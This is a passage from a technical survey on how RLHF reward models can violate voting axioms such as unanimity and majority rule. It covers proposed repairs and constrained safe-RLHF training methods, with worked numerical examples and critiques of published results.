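We add a near copy of each response: a′ = (2 − δ, 1), b′ = (1 − δ, 1) and c′ = (−δ, 2δ), where δ is a small positive number. Voters with direction (1, 1) give c′ a score of −δ + 2δ = δ, and the voter with direction (−1, 0) also gives it δ. All three therefore prefer c′ to c, which scores 0. They disagree about every other pair.

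The six responses form 15 pairs. Twelve of them nearly repeat the original three comparisons, four times each. The other three compare a response with its copy and add an almost constant amount to the loss. The best weights therefore stay close to (0.47, 0), which gives c′ a reward of about −0.47δ. With δ = 0.01, the best weights are about (0.456, 0.023), and c′ gets −0.004. This ranks c′ below c, although every voter prefers c′. The ranking also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the two like-minded voters are a majority and a linear reward can produce their ranking.

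The published proof contains a mistake, though Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) say in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that it can be corrected. The proof places the copy of c at (−h, kh), with h positive and k between 0 and 1. Voters with direction (1, 1) would then give the copy a score of (k − 1)h, which is negative, so they would prefer the original. Giving those voters the direction (1, 2/k) fixes this, because the copy then scores h. Placing the copy at (−δ, 2δ), as above, also works for the Bradley–Terry loss.

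The reversal is small, with a gap between c and c′ of at most about 0.01, and it disappears once δ exceeds about 0.07. But a reward model also has to score responses that were not in its training data. With the weights (0.456, 0.023), a new response at (−10, 20) gets a reward of −4.1, although all three voters would give it a score of 10 and strongly prefer it to c. Training to the ideal RLHF policy with β = 1 would divide the new response's odds against c by about 60. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore also define a wider version of Pareto optimality, which covers every difference in features that all voters would welcome, even if the training data contain no example of it.

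### How disagreement limits the weights

If all voters had the same ranking and a linear reward could produce it, the fitted reward would agree with every preference. When a reward ranks every pair correctly, doubling its weights widens every gap and lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the weights grow. If a reward ranks even one pair incorrectly, its loss can't fall below the loss from a tie on that pair.

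Disagreement among voters keeps the weights θ from growing without limit. When two-thirds of voters prefer A to B, the loss on that pair is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by ln 2, or about 0.69, and rises if the gap is smaller or larger. Every disputed pair limits the weights in this way, and Hollender and Kraiczy compare the combined effect to a fixed budget for the size of θ. Pairs whose options differ most in their features, or whose feature differences point in a common direction, have the most influence over how training uses that budget.

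In the counterexample with δ = 0.01, a and c are a hundred times as far apart as c′ and c. Raising c′ to the level of c would require weights of about (0.37, 0.18). This would lower the loss on the unanimous pair by 0.002 per voter but raise it on the other 14 pairs by about 0.008. The reversal therefore occurs at the true optimum, and longer training would not remove it.

A limit on the weights can cause a reversal even with a single voter. In a version of Hollender and Kraiczy's example, the voter has direction (0.1, 1) and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The voter scores them 0.1, 0 and 0.009, so the voter prefers c to b. If θ must have length 1, the loss depends almost entirely on how far a is ahead of the other two, and the best θ is close to (1, 0). Response c then scores about −0.01, which is below b's score of 0.

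Pareto optimality is closely connected to monotonicity. If at least one change would please every voter, a linear reward satisfies the wider version of Pareto optimality exactly when it is a weighted sum of the voters' own scores, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. This follows from Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. In the counterexample, the fitted reward (0.47, 0) equals 0 times the majority's score minus 0.47 times the minority's. If the voters are principles, training on this reward ignores one principle and encourages the policy to violate the other. Among a, b and c, the majority's score rises whenever the minority's falls, so the comparisons can't distinguish following one principle from opposing the other.

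### Larger models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible rewards, namely polynomials of any fixed degree *d*, can still violate both axioms, even with two features and three voters. Their theorem applies to losses that are strictly convex, bounded below, differentiable and increasing at zero, including the Bradley–Terry loss but not the hinge loss.

In their construction, two voters care only about getting more of the first feature, *x*, and one cares only about getting more of the second, *y*. One response is at (0, 0) and another at (δ, δ). Along the list of remaining responses, *x* rises and *y* falls faster, so −x − y also rises. Hollender and Kraiczy position these responses so that, when δ is zero, −x − y gives every response its ideal reward (the one it would get if training could set each reward separately). They use *d* + 1 points on each of *d* lines, which ensures that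 no other polynomial of degree *d* or less fits as well. For small positive δ, the best polynomial stays close to −x − y, so the response at (δ, δ) gets about −2δ and ranks below the one at (0, 0), even though all three voters prefer it.

For a reward of degree d, the construction needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic one and 112 for degree 10.

A second theorem covers neural networks with one hidden layer of *d* ReLU units, for any *d* of at least 2. For each width, there is a finite W such that a network with all its parameters between −W and W can violate Pareto optimality. The bound ensures that a best network exists and that a small change in the data can't make every best network very different from the earlier ones. The number of responses grows with the cube of the width, from 27 for two units to 1,683 for ten. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture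 that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

In both theorems, the model's size is fixed before the data is chosen. For a given dataset, a large enough network could score every response separately, and the violation would disappear. Reward models with billions of parameters may come close to this on their training data. But developers often stop training early, which also tends to keep the weights small, and the one-voter example suggests that early stopping could cause reversals too.

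### When every response has its own score

If training can set each reward separately, Bradley–Terry fitting turns into a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, established this for RLHF, building on a result that goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The Borda count of a response is the probability that a random voter prefers it to a random alternative. At the optimum, as in the counterexample, predicted wins match actual wins:

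$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count always gets a higher reward. The result assumes that the developer knows the true share of voters on each side of every pair.

The Borda count respects unanimity. If every voter prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to some third response C also prefers A to C. So A does at least as well as B against every other response, and it beats B in every direct comparison.

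Noothigattu and colleagues prove a similar result for actual datasets, in which some pairs may have more comparisons than others, but they first had to weaken the axiom. Suppose A beats B in 100 comparisons, B beats C in one, and C beats A in one. Each pair is unanimous, so a rule that never gave the loser a higher reward than the winner would have to give all three the same reward, even though A should clearly rank above B. The weaker axiom requires A's reward to be at least as high as B's only if A wins most of its comparisons with B and also wins more and loses fewer comparisons than B against every other response.

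Unrestricted rewards do better because any two can be swapped, and the proof relies on this. If B had the higher reward, swapping the two rewards would make the recorded choices more probable, so the original rewards couldn't have been the best fit. A linear model usually can't make this swap, because changing its weights also changes the rewards of other responses.

Standard training can violate majority rule even when the rewards are unrestricted. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the first choice of a majority and beats each other colour by three votes to two. But red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest Borda count. Bradley–Terry fitting gives red a reward about 0.3 higher than blue's, which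 implies that 42% of people prefer blue to red, although 60% do.

Red wins only because green is on the list. Without green, blue would get the higher reward. The other responses a developer happens to sample can therefore decide which of two responses ranks higher. Halpern and colleagues add that the Borda count favours responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable, and critics object that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

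### How much the worst cases matter

The impossibility theorems prove that some datasets cause violations, but they don't show that typical datasets do. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they didn't aim to outperform RLHF. Still, collecting more answers from the same voters wouldn't prevent the violation in their counterexample, because those voters already rank every response.

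RLHF also does fairly well by another standard. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* compares a trained model's average usefulness across users with the best possible average. If the responses in the training data come from the same distribution as the model's outputs before RLHF, the trained model's average can be nearly optimal. Otherwise some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the two distributions differ greatly. A model can have a good average and still reverse some unanimous preferences, particularly between responses that are nearly the same.

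Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well if it violates such basic axioms. They answer that developers usually collect at most one label for each comparison. The recorded share of votes for a response in each comparison is then 0 or 1, so its Borda count depends only on how many others it beats. If the labels form a single ranking of *n* responses, the top one beats *n* − 1 others, the next beats *n* − 2, and so on, so fitting reproduces the ranking, although the gaps between the rewards grow without limit. A response that beats all the others also comes first, even if some of the others form a cycle. Many developers take a majority vote among several labellers before fitting, which has the same effect.

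This explains less than it seems to, because the recorded majority on each pair may be one person's answer. Suppose a developer asks one randomly chosen person about each pair of colours, using a different person each time. The answers match the population's majority ranking only if both comparisons with blue favour blue, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises a related concern, that labels pooled from unrepresentative contractors don't reflect society's preferences.

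Nasipuri and colleagues note that the result of Xiao and colleagues also assumes unrestricted rewards. If a real reward model is trained on a thousand similar prompts, each with one label, and 60% of the labels favour the same kind of answer, it will probably learn a 60% preference. The votes are then fractional again, and the model's ranking can differ from the majority's.

Violations of majority rule are easier to defend than violations of unanimity. If 51% of voters follow one direction and 49% another, pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to follow the larger group on every pair, and to switch completely if 2% of voters change sides. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that a compromise between the two directions may often be better. A majority ranking may also rarely exist when there are many responses to compare. According to Xiao and colleagues, even with three labellers, the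 probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

That defence does not apply when a reward reverses a preference that every voter shares. Language models produce many slight variations of the same answer, so real data contain many pairs whose features differ only slightly, like c and c′. Nasipuri and colleagues found reversals of unanimous preferences outside constructed examples when they fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward to people's rankings of AI-written statements.

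## Enforcing unanimity and majority rule, and what it costs

Loss minimisation can reverse a unanimous preference because it weighs that preference against disputed ones. A developer can instead impose unanimity as a constraint, change which comparisons go into training, or compute the reward from each voter's own scores. Each fix needs either a special kind of data or more information than a pool of comparisons contains, and some work only for responses in the dataset.

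### Filling the ranking from the top

Ge and colleagues propose a rule called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority. Sorting by this score would satisfy both voting axioms, but a linear reward often can't produce the sorted ranking. The rule therefore builds a ranking that a linear reward can produce:

1. Consider only linear rewards that respect every unanimous preference.
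2. Go through the responses from the highest Copeland score down, and give first place to the first one that such a reward can rank first.
3. Keep that placement, fill second place in the same way, and continue to the bottom.

Each check is a small linear program, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses.

In the earlier example with three specialised responses, their mirror images and a compromise, the compromise beats all six other responses, but no linear reward can rank it first. The rule instead gives first place to the specialist with the next-highest score and second place to the compromise. The complete ranking is identical to one voter's. That voter's ranking prevails only because the other two voters care slightly more about that voter's favourite feature than about each other's.

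The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a response first if most voters do, and keeps a first-place response there if a voter moves it up. But merging two groups of voters can change the outcome even when the rule gives both groups the same ranking. In an example by Ge and colleagues, response *a* has a higher Copeland score than *b* in each group (5 to 4 and 6 to 5), but *b* leads 6 to 5 after the groups are merged. A linear version of Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with voters on the fewest pairs, avoids this problem but violates Pareto optimality.

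These guarantees assume that each voter's ranking comes from some linear reward. Any one voter's ranking then respects all unanimous preferences, so step 1 always leaves at least one reward. Without this assumption, step 1 may leave none. In the earlier example of responses that differ only in their level of detail, the rule returns nothing if everyone prefers the middle level.

The rule needs only the majority's choice on each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, not complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both by sampling. A small sample can be enough to identify a lopsided majority, but a few matching answers don't show that everyone agrees.

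### Why majorities are not enough

A simpler repair is to replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice and fit the reward to those choices. Ge and colleagues prove that this satisfies pairwise majority consistency. But they also prove that no rule can satisfy Pareto optimality if it returns a linear reward and depends only on the majority's choices.

Their proof extends the compromise example to four features and five voters. The compromise now scores 1/5 on every feature and again beats every other response by majority. No linear reward can rank it first, so the rule must place some other response above it, such as the specialist in the first feature. Ge and colleagues then construct five rankings that produce the same majorities, but in which every voter prefers the compromise to that specialist. They do the same for every other response the rule might have placed on top. Because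 the majorities are identical, the rule returns the same reward in all these cases, and in at least one of them that reward reverses a unanimous preference.

### Adding slack to a linear reward

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that voters are linear. They add an adjustable number, called slack, to the linear reward of each response:

$$r(a) = \theta\cdot x_a + \varepsilon_a$$

A linear program then looks for the smallest total slack that satisfies a list P of preferences:

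$$\begin{aligned} \min_{\theta,\,\varepsilon}\ \ & \sum_a |\varepsilon_a| \\ \text{subject to}\ \ & \theta\cdot(x_a - x_b) + \varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b \ \ge\ \eta && \text{for every preference } a \succ b \text{ in } P \\ & -1 \le \theta_j \le 1 && \text{for every weight} \end{aligned}$$

The margin η is the smallest acceptable gap between two rewards. The limits on the weights fix the scale, since larger weights could otherwise widen a gap without penalty.

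P contains the majority's preferences, including the unanimous ones, unless they form a cycle. To break cycles, Nasipuri and colleagues sort the responses by the number of majority contests they lose, fewest first, and delete every preference that contradicts this order. This never deletes a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers A to B, any response that beats A also beats B, and so does A itself, so B loses at least one more contest than A and comes later in the order. But in a plain three-way cycle, each response loses once, so which majority preference is deleted depends on an arbitrary tie-break.

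The program always has a solution, because slack alone can space the responses η apart in any order. The adjusted reward therefore satisfies both axioms on the responses in the dataset, whatever the voters' rankings.

Nasipuri and colleagues give a small example with one voter and four responses, each with a single feature. The feature values, in the voter's order from best to worst, are −1, −2, 60, −3. With η = 1, the optimal weight is −1/62, or about −0.016, which gives the following rewards.

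| Feature, in the voter's order | Linear part | Slack | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.016 | 1.016 | 1.032 |
| −2 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 60 | −0.968 | 0 | −0.968 |
| −3 | 0.048 | −2.016 | −1.968 |

The total rewards match the voter's ranking, with slack of 3.032. But the linear part alone ranks the responses in the order −3, −2, −1, 60, which reverses four of the six pairs, while any positive weight would reverse only two.

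The linear part matters because a new response has features but no slack value. Each slack value belongs to one response in the dataset, and the program provides no way to predict it for another. Nearly every response during policy training is new, so developers can use only θ, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for pairs that the linear part gets wrong. Counting those pairs exactly leads to an integer program that is too slow to solve, so they penalise the total shortfall instead:

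$$\lambda \sum_{(a,b)\in P} \max\big(0,\ \eta - \theta\cdot(x_a - x_b)\big)$$

They report that, with λ = 30, this program finds a weight of 0.0158 in the example, which reverses only two pairs and needs slack of 4.95. Their formula doesn't give that result. The shortfalls add up to 6.88 at a weight of 0.0158, but only 5.10 at −1/62. The slack is also lower at −1/62, so that weight remains optimal for every λ. The response at 60 is so far from the others that its pairs dominate the sum, much as distant pairs dominate an ordinary loss.

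The theorem about majorities applies here too. The program treats a unanimous preference like any other majority preference, so θ depends only on the majority's choices. For some sets of voters, θ on its own must reverse a unanimous preference, even if every voter is linear.

### Testing whether slack is necessary

The same program can show that a linear reward is enough. If the optimal slack is zero, θ alone satisfies every preference in P. Positive slack doesn't prove that a linear reward is insufficient, because the margin may be too large for the permitted weights.

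By Gordan's theorem, some linear reward satisfies every preference in P exactly when there is no way to multiply the differences x_a − x_b by non-negative numbers, not all zero, and get a sum of zero. In the example, the voter prefers −1 to −2, a difference of 1, and −1 to 60, a difference of −61. Since 61 × 1 + 1 × (−61) = 0, no weight satisfies both preferences. With *d* features and at most *d* + 1 responses, a linear reward can produce any ranking unless the responses' feature vectors are affinely dependent.

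### Results on people's rankings

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the program with the shortfall penalty on data from a Google DeepMind study of democratic deliberation. For each question, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Nasipuri's team sampled 500 questions and used a text-embedding model to turn each statement, together with its question, into 768 features. They also tried smaller feature sets. The table gives the share of preferences that the linear part reverses.

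| Features | All preferences: slack program | All preferences: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous: slack program | Unanimous: Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | 8.34% |
| 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% |
| 768 | 1.39% | 17.51% | 0.44% | 2.24% |

Nasipuri and colleagues scored both methods on the preferences they had used for fitting and report no results on new questions, so the large improvement in the last row may not generalise. Three consecutive comparisons determine a ranking of four statements, so the 500 questions supply about 1,500 comparisons that don't follow from others. A model with 768 weights has ample capacity to fit these one by one. The smaller feature sets keep the directions in which the statements vary most, so the last 268 features describe the least variation. Adding them cut violations from 13.31% to 1.39%, which looks more like memorising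 the dataset than learning what people value.

The comparison may also be unfair to Bradley–Terry fitting, which the researchers stopped after at most 100 iterations. Even so, Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the slack program in the versions with 150 and 500 features. This is probably because Bradley–Terry uses the vote counts, so a 5–0 pair has more influence than a 3–2 pair, while the slack program gives both the same margin and penalty.

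### Choosing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary loss minimisation and change the data. They treat each comparison as the difference between two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. In their idealised dataset, every direction is equally common and every difference has length 1. Any linear reward that minimises the loss on this dataset satisfies the wider version of Pareto optimality, which also covers responses outside the dataset. The theorem assumes at least two voters with distinct directions and a convex loss that never decreases, has a lower bound and rises at zero, such as the Bradley–Terry loss.

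For the Bradley–Terry loss, a short calculation shows why. Let v_i be voter i's direction, scaled to length 1, and w_i that voter's share of the votes. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\int \sigma(\theta\cdot x)\,x\,dx \;=\; \sum_i w_i \int_{v_i\cdot x>0} x\,dx \;=\; c\sum_i w_i v_i$$

where the integrals run over directions x and c is a positive constant. By symmetry, the left-hand side points in the same direction as θ. The optimal reward therefore points along the weighted average of the voters' directions. If every voter likes a change, it has a positive product with every v_i, and so with θ.

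In the original counterexample, two voters had direction (1, 1) and one had (−1, 0). All three preferred c′ to c, but the trained reward function ranked c higher. With uniform comparisons, θ would point along (0.14, 0.47) and rank c′ higher.

The formula also shows why majority rule still fails, a failure Hollender and Kraiczy prove for strictly convex losses. If 51% of voters care only about one feature and 49% care only about another, the weights are proportional to 0.51 and 0.49. A change that adds 1 to the majority's feature and subtracts 2 from the other then lowers the reward, although 51% of voters want it.

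In real comparisons, the differences between options vary in length as well as direction, and uniform directions alone don't guarantee Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a counterexample with two nearly opposed voters, where differences are slightly longer in some directions than in others. Developers can fix this by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss, which doesn't change any linear voter's preference.

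Uniform directions are much harder to arrange. Responses from a language model may vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others, so developers would have to give the rare directions more weight or collect new comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a finite dataset would need. Uniformity also depends on the chosen features, since doubling the scale of one feature changes which datasets count as uniform. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether any representation of text provides a natural standard of uniformity.

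### Duplicated responses

Extra copies of a response can change a fitted ranking even when people's opinions stay the same. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, red had the highest Borda count, although a majority preferred blue to red. Suppose the dataset contains four nearly identical shades of blue instead of one, with each response counted as tied with itself and the shades of blue counted as tied with each other. Red's total then rises from 9.5 votes to 15.5, while the total for each shade of blue rises from 8.5 to 16. With no limits on the rewards, Bradley–Terry fitting now ranks blue above red.

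Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose an axiom to rule this out, called robustness to approximate clones. It requires that adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes the learned rewards. They define similarity by a distance between responses, such as embedding distance, and assume that each annotator values similar responses similarly. They prove that standard fitting violates the axiom, even when the data reflect the population's preferences exactly.

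Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving less weight to responses that resemble others and more to unusual ones. If the four blues share the weight of one response, the totals return to 9.5 for red and 8.5 for blue. They prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones. They also tested it on answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators and neural networks as reward models. Adding near-copies to the dataset changed the standard reward significantly more than the weighted one.

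The weights don't enforce majority rule. In the colour example, they restore red to first place even though the majority prefers blue. They also don't fix the counterexample to unanimity. Each response in it has exactly one near copy, so if only the copies count as similar, all the weights are about equal and the optimum hardly changes.

Procaccia and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average of the annotators' rewards from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data and only two annotators and two responses. Suppose one annotator's reward for A is 10 higher than for B, and the other's is 1.39 lower. Together they choose A about 60% of the time. If the first gap were 1,000 instead of 10, that rate would barely change, but the average gap would rise from about 4 to about 500.

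### Unanimity from each principle's scores

A monotone reward can guarantee unanimity without any condition on the comparisons, provided that the voters' own scores are its inputs. Suppose the voters are principles, principle *i* gives each response a score s_i, and the reward is f(s₁, …, s_n), with f strictly increasing in every score. If every principle scores A above B, one can change B's scores into A's one at a time, and the reward rises at each step:

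$$\begin{aligned} r(B) = f\big(s_1(B), s_2(B), \dots, s_n(B)\big) &< f\big(s_1(A), s_2(B), \dots, s_n(B)\big) \\ &< \cdots < f\big(s_1(A), s_2(A), \dots, s_n(A)\big) = r(A) \end{aligned}$$

This holds for every possible response. The monotone networks described earlier can serve as f if we add a small positive multiple of each score to their output.

To use this result, a developer needs a score under every principle for every response, including future ones, and each principle's scores must rank responses correctly by that principle. This is realistic for a handful of principles with a grader for each. For human voters, the developer would need a separate reward model for each person, which requires recording who made each comparison and collecting enough comparisons from everyone. Ge and colleagues mention inferring each voter's complete ranking by fitting a weight vector to their answers.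 A sum of those vectors with positive weights would respect unanimity among the fitted rankings, though not necessarily among the people themselves.

Unanimity is a weak requirement. The construction still satisfies it if f is strictly increasing in one score and never decreases in the others. For example, a reward equal to the helpfulness score satisfies Pareto optimality across helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, even though it ignores the last two. It gives a response a lower reward than any other response that is better on all three, but a very helpful and harmful response can still receive the highest reward.

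### What cycles make impossible

None of these repairs can satisfy every majority when the majorities form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how this limit interacts with the model's representation, the features it computes from a text before scoring it. Two responses with the same features must get the same reward.

Their example has three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Annotators prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each with probability 2/3. A representation that keeps only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third, so it predicts a probability of 1/2 for that pair instead of 2/3. A representation with both features distinguishes all three responses but still can't fit the preferences. To match a probability of 2/3,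 the reward must drop by ln 2 at each step, for a total of 3 ln 2. But the steps lead back to the first response, so the drops must add up to zero.

Dong and colleagues split the excess loss of any reward into two corresponding parts. Let p be the annotators' true probability of preferring one response to another, and p̃ the average of p over all pairs that look the same in the representation. The excess is measured against an ideal predictor that knows every p:

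$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

Here Δr is the difference between the two rewards. The embedding loss comes from distinctions that the representation discards. The agreement cost comes from preferences that remain visible but that the reward doesn't match. Applied to the example, with the best reward for each representation, the formula gives these averages over pairs of different responses:

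| Representation | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The richer representation moves the loss from one column to the other without changing the total.

In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues, Dong and colleagues found that adding dimensions to the representation lowered embedding loss but raised agreement cost. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate size.

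The split alone can't explain that minimum. If a larger representation keeps everything in the smaller one, a reward built on it can ignore the new features and match any reward built on the smaller one, so the lowest achievable total never rises as the representation grows. A higher measured total at large sizes must have another cause, such as incomplete optimisation.

Dong and colleagues also argue that training the representation and the reward together won't reliably find the best balance. In their model, each round shifts the distribution of responses towards those with higher rewards, and the process can settle only when all remaining responses have the same reward. But their update leaves out RLHF's penalty for moving away from a starting model. With that penalty, the ideal policy is a stable distribution over responses with different rewards.

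Discarding features to hide cycles also conflicts with unanimity. If everyone prefers A to B but A and B have the same representation, both get the same reward, which already violates Pareto optimality.

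## Constraining the trained policy instead of the reward

Even when a reward satisfies every voting axiom, how often the trained policy gives harmful responses also depends on the starting model and how far training moves the policy from it. A developer can limit harm directly by training the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its expected harm below a stated level.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) established this approach for language models. *BeaverTails* (2023), which supplied the preference data for much of the later work, describes an earlier run of the same method on the same starting model, Alpaca-7B.

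### A reward model, a cost model and a limit

Dai and colleagues asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately. Annotators labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, fraud or self-harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 69.0% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of the safety comparisons, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

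The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model *r*. The harm data train a cost model *c*, a second learned function that gives more harmful responses higher scores. Its loss for a pair in which response A is more harmful than response B is

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(A)-c(B)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_A\,c(A)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_B\,c(B)\big)$$

where *s* is 1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Without them, only the gaps between costs would matter, and a cost of zero would mean nothing in particular.

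Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every response, so that no response to any prompt could have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c]\le\tau$$

Here τ is the limit. (The penalty for drifting from the starting model still applies, but the formulas here leave it out.) The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a price λ, called the multiplier:

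$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ \mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-\tau\big)$$

Training alternates between two steps. The policy learns from the combined reward r − λc for a while, and then the multiplier changes according to

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-\tau\big)$$

In their last round of training, Dai and colleagues started with λ = 1, a step size α of 0.04 and a limit of −3 on the average cost. Suppose the average cost is 2 at first, which exceeds the limit by 5. The first update raises ln λ from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.2, and λ rises to 1.22. If the higher λ then brings the average cost down to −5, which is 2 below the limit, the next update gives ln λ = 0.2 − 0.04 × 1.22 × 2 = 0.10, and λ falls to 1.11.

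Such changes in λ can reverse a preference between two answers. Suppose a cautious answer has reward 2 and cost −1, and a fuller one has reward 4.1 and cost 1. The fuller answer scores higher at λ = 1, by 3.1 to 3.0, but the cautious one scores higher at λ = 1.22, by 3.22 to 2.88.

After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the policy's responses harmful, compared with 53.08% for Alpaca-7B, and human evaluators also found the policy more helpful. These gains can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because from the second round on the researchers also wrote new prompts to attack the model and added them to the training data. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier update to models that read images as well as text.

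### What an average hides

Suppose 90% of a policy's responses have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 5. The average is −0.4, so the policy meets a limit of 0 even though one response in ten is harmful. With these two costs, the limit would allow up to about 17% of responses to be harmful.

The negative costs of harmless responses offset the positive costs of harmful ones. If the policy learns to make its harmless answers blander, so that each has a cost of −2 instead of −1, the limit allows up to 29% of responses to be harmful. The per-response constraint that Dai and colleagues started from would rule out all of these policies.

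A cost of 1 for each harmful response and 0 for each harmless one would close this loophole, because the average would then be the share of harmful responses. But making a response less harmful would not lower its cost unless the response became harmless. Dai and colleagues tried something similar. They used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost and found that it reduced harm much less than their cost model did.

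### Testing the limit on held-out prompts

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost during training, so a policy that appears to meet the limit may have been lucky with its sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final exam. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training, has the finished policy answer them, and computes an upper bound on its average cost:

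$$\bar c+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here c̄ is the average cost of the *m* held-out responses, *s* is their standard deviation, and *t* comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the confidence required. If the bound is at or below the limit, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might use the starting model instead. Training uses a stricter version of the constraint so that the policy is likely to pass this test.

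The policy with 10% harmful responses has a standard deviation of 1.8. If 25 held-out responses had its typical average of −0.4, the bound at 90% confidence would be −0.4 + 0.47 = 0.07, and the policy would fail a limit of 0. With 100 responses, the bound would be −0.4 + 0.23 = −0.17, and the policy would pass. The larger sample makes the developer more certain of the average but doesn't reduce the share of harmful responses.

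The theorem says that the method returns a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit with a probability of at most δ, which the developer chooses. It assumes that the average of the held-out costs is normally distributed, which is nearly true for large samples, and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. A developer who keeps retraining and retesting on the same held-out prompts until a policy passes also loses the guarantee. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with 0 even when the limit is lower, so an implementation has to subtract the limit from each score first.)

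In 30 training runs with the small model Qwen2-1.5B, a limit of 0 and δ = 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that exceeded the limit. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a method with a true failure rate of 9.5% would produce 30 runs without a failure one time in 20. Every policy also passed the safety test, so the runs don't show whether the test rejects policies that exceed the limit.

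A second experiment used Llama 3.2 3B, with 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 held out. HC-RLHF met all five limits tested, from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers more harmless than Safe RLHF's 46% of the time and less harmless 29% of the time. It judged them more helpful 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time.

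### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that a changing multiplier makes training unstable. The standard theory of such methods guarantees the limit only for an average over all the policies that training passes through, and nobody can usefully average the parameters of a large language model. They fix λ in advance and charge only for violations:

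$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[c]-\tau\big)$$

They prove that if rewards lie between −R and R and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε and is at least as helpful as the best policy that respects the limit.

As stated, the theorem is off by a factor of two. Let R = 1 and ε = 0.1, so λ = 10 should be enough. Suppose a refusal has reward −1 and a cost exactly at the limit, and a harmful answer has reward 1 and a cost 0.15 above the limit. Always refusing scores −1. Always giving the harmful answer scores higher, at 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5, even though its cost exceeds the limit by more than 0.1. The bound holds if λ is at least 2R/ε, or if rewards can't be negative.

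The correction matters little in practice, because Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment instead of using the bound. This can work because, if the policy can set each response's probability separately, any fixed λ above the multiplier that solves the Lagrangian problem makes the best policy meet the limit exactly. But a developer doesn't know that multiplier in advance, and training may not find the best policy, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets the limit.

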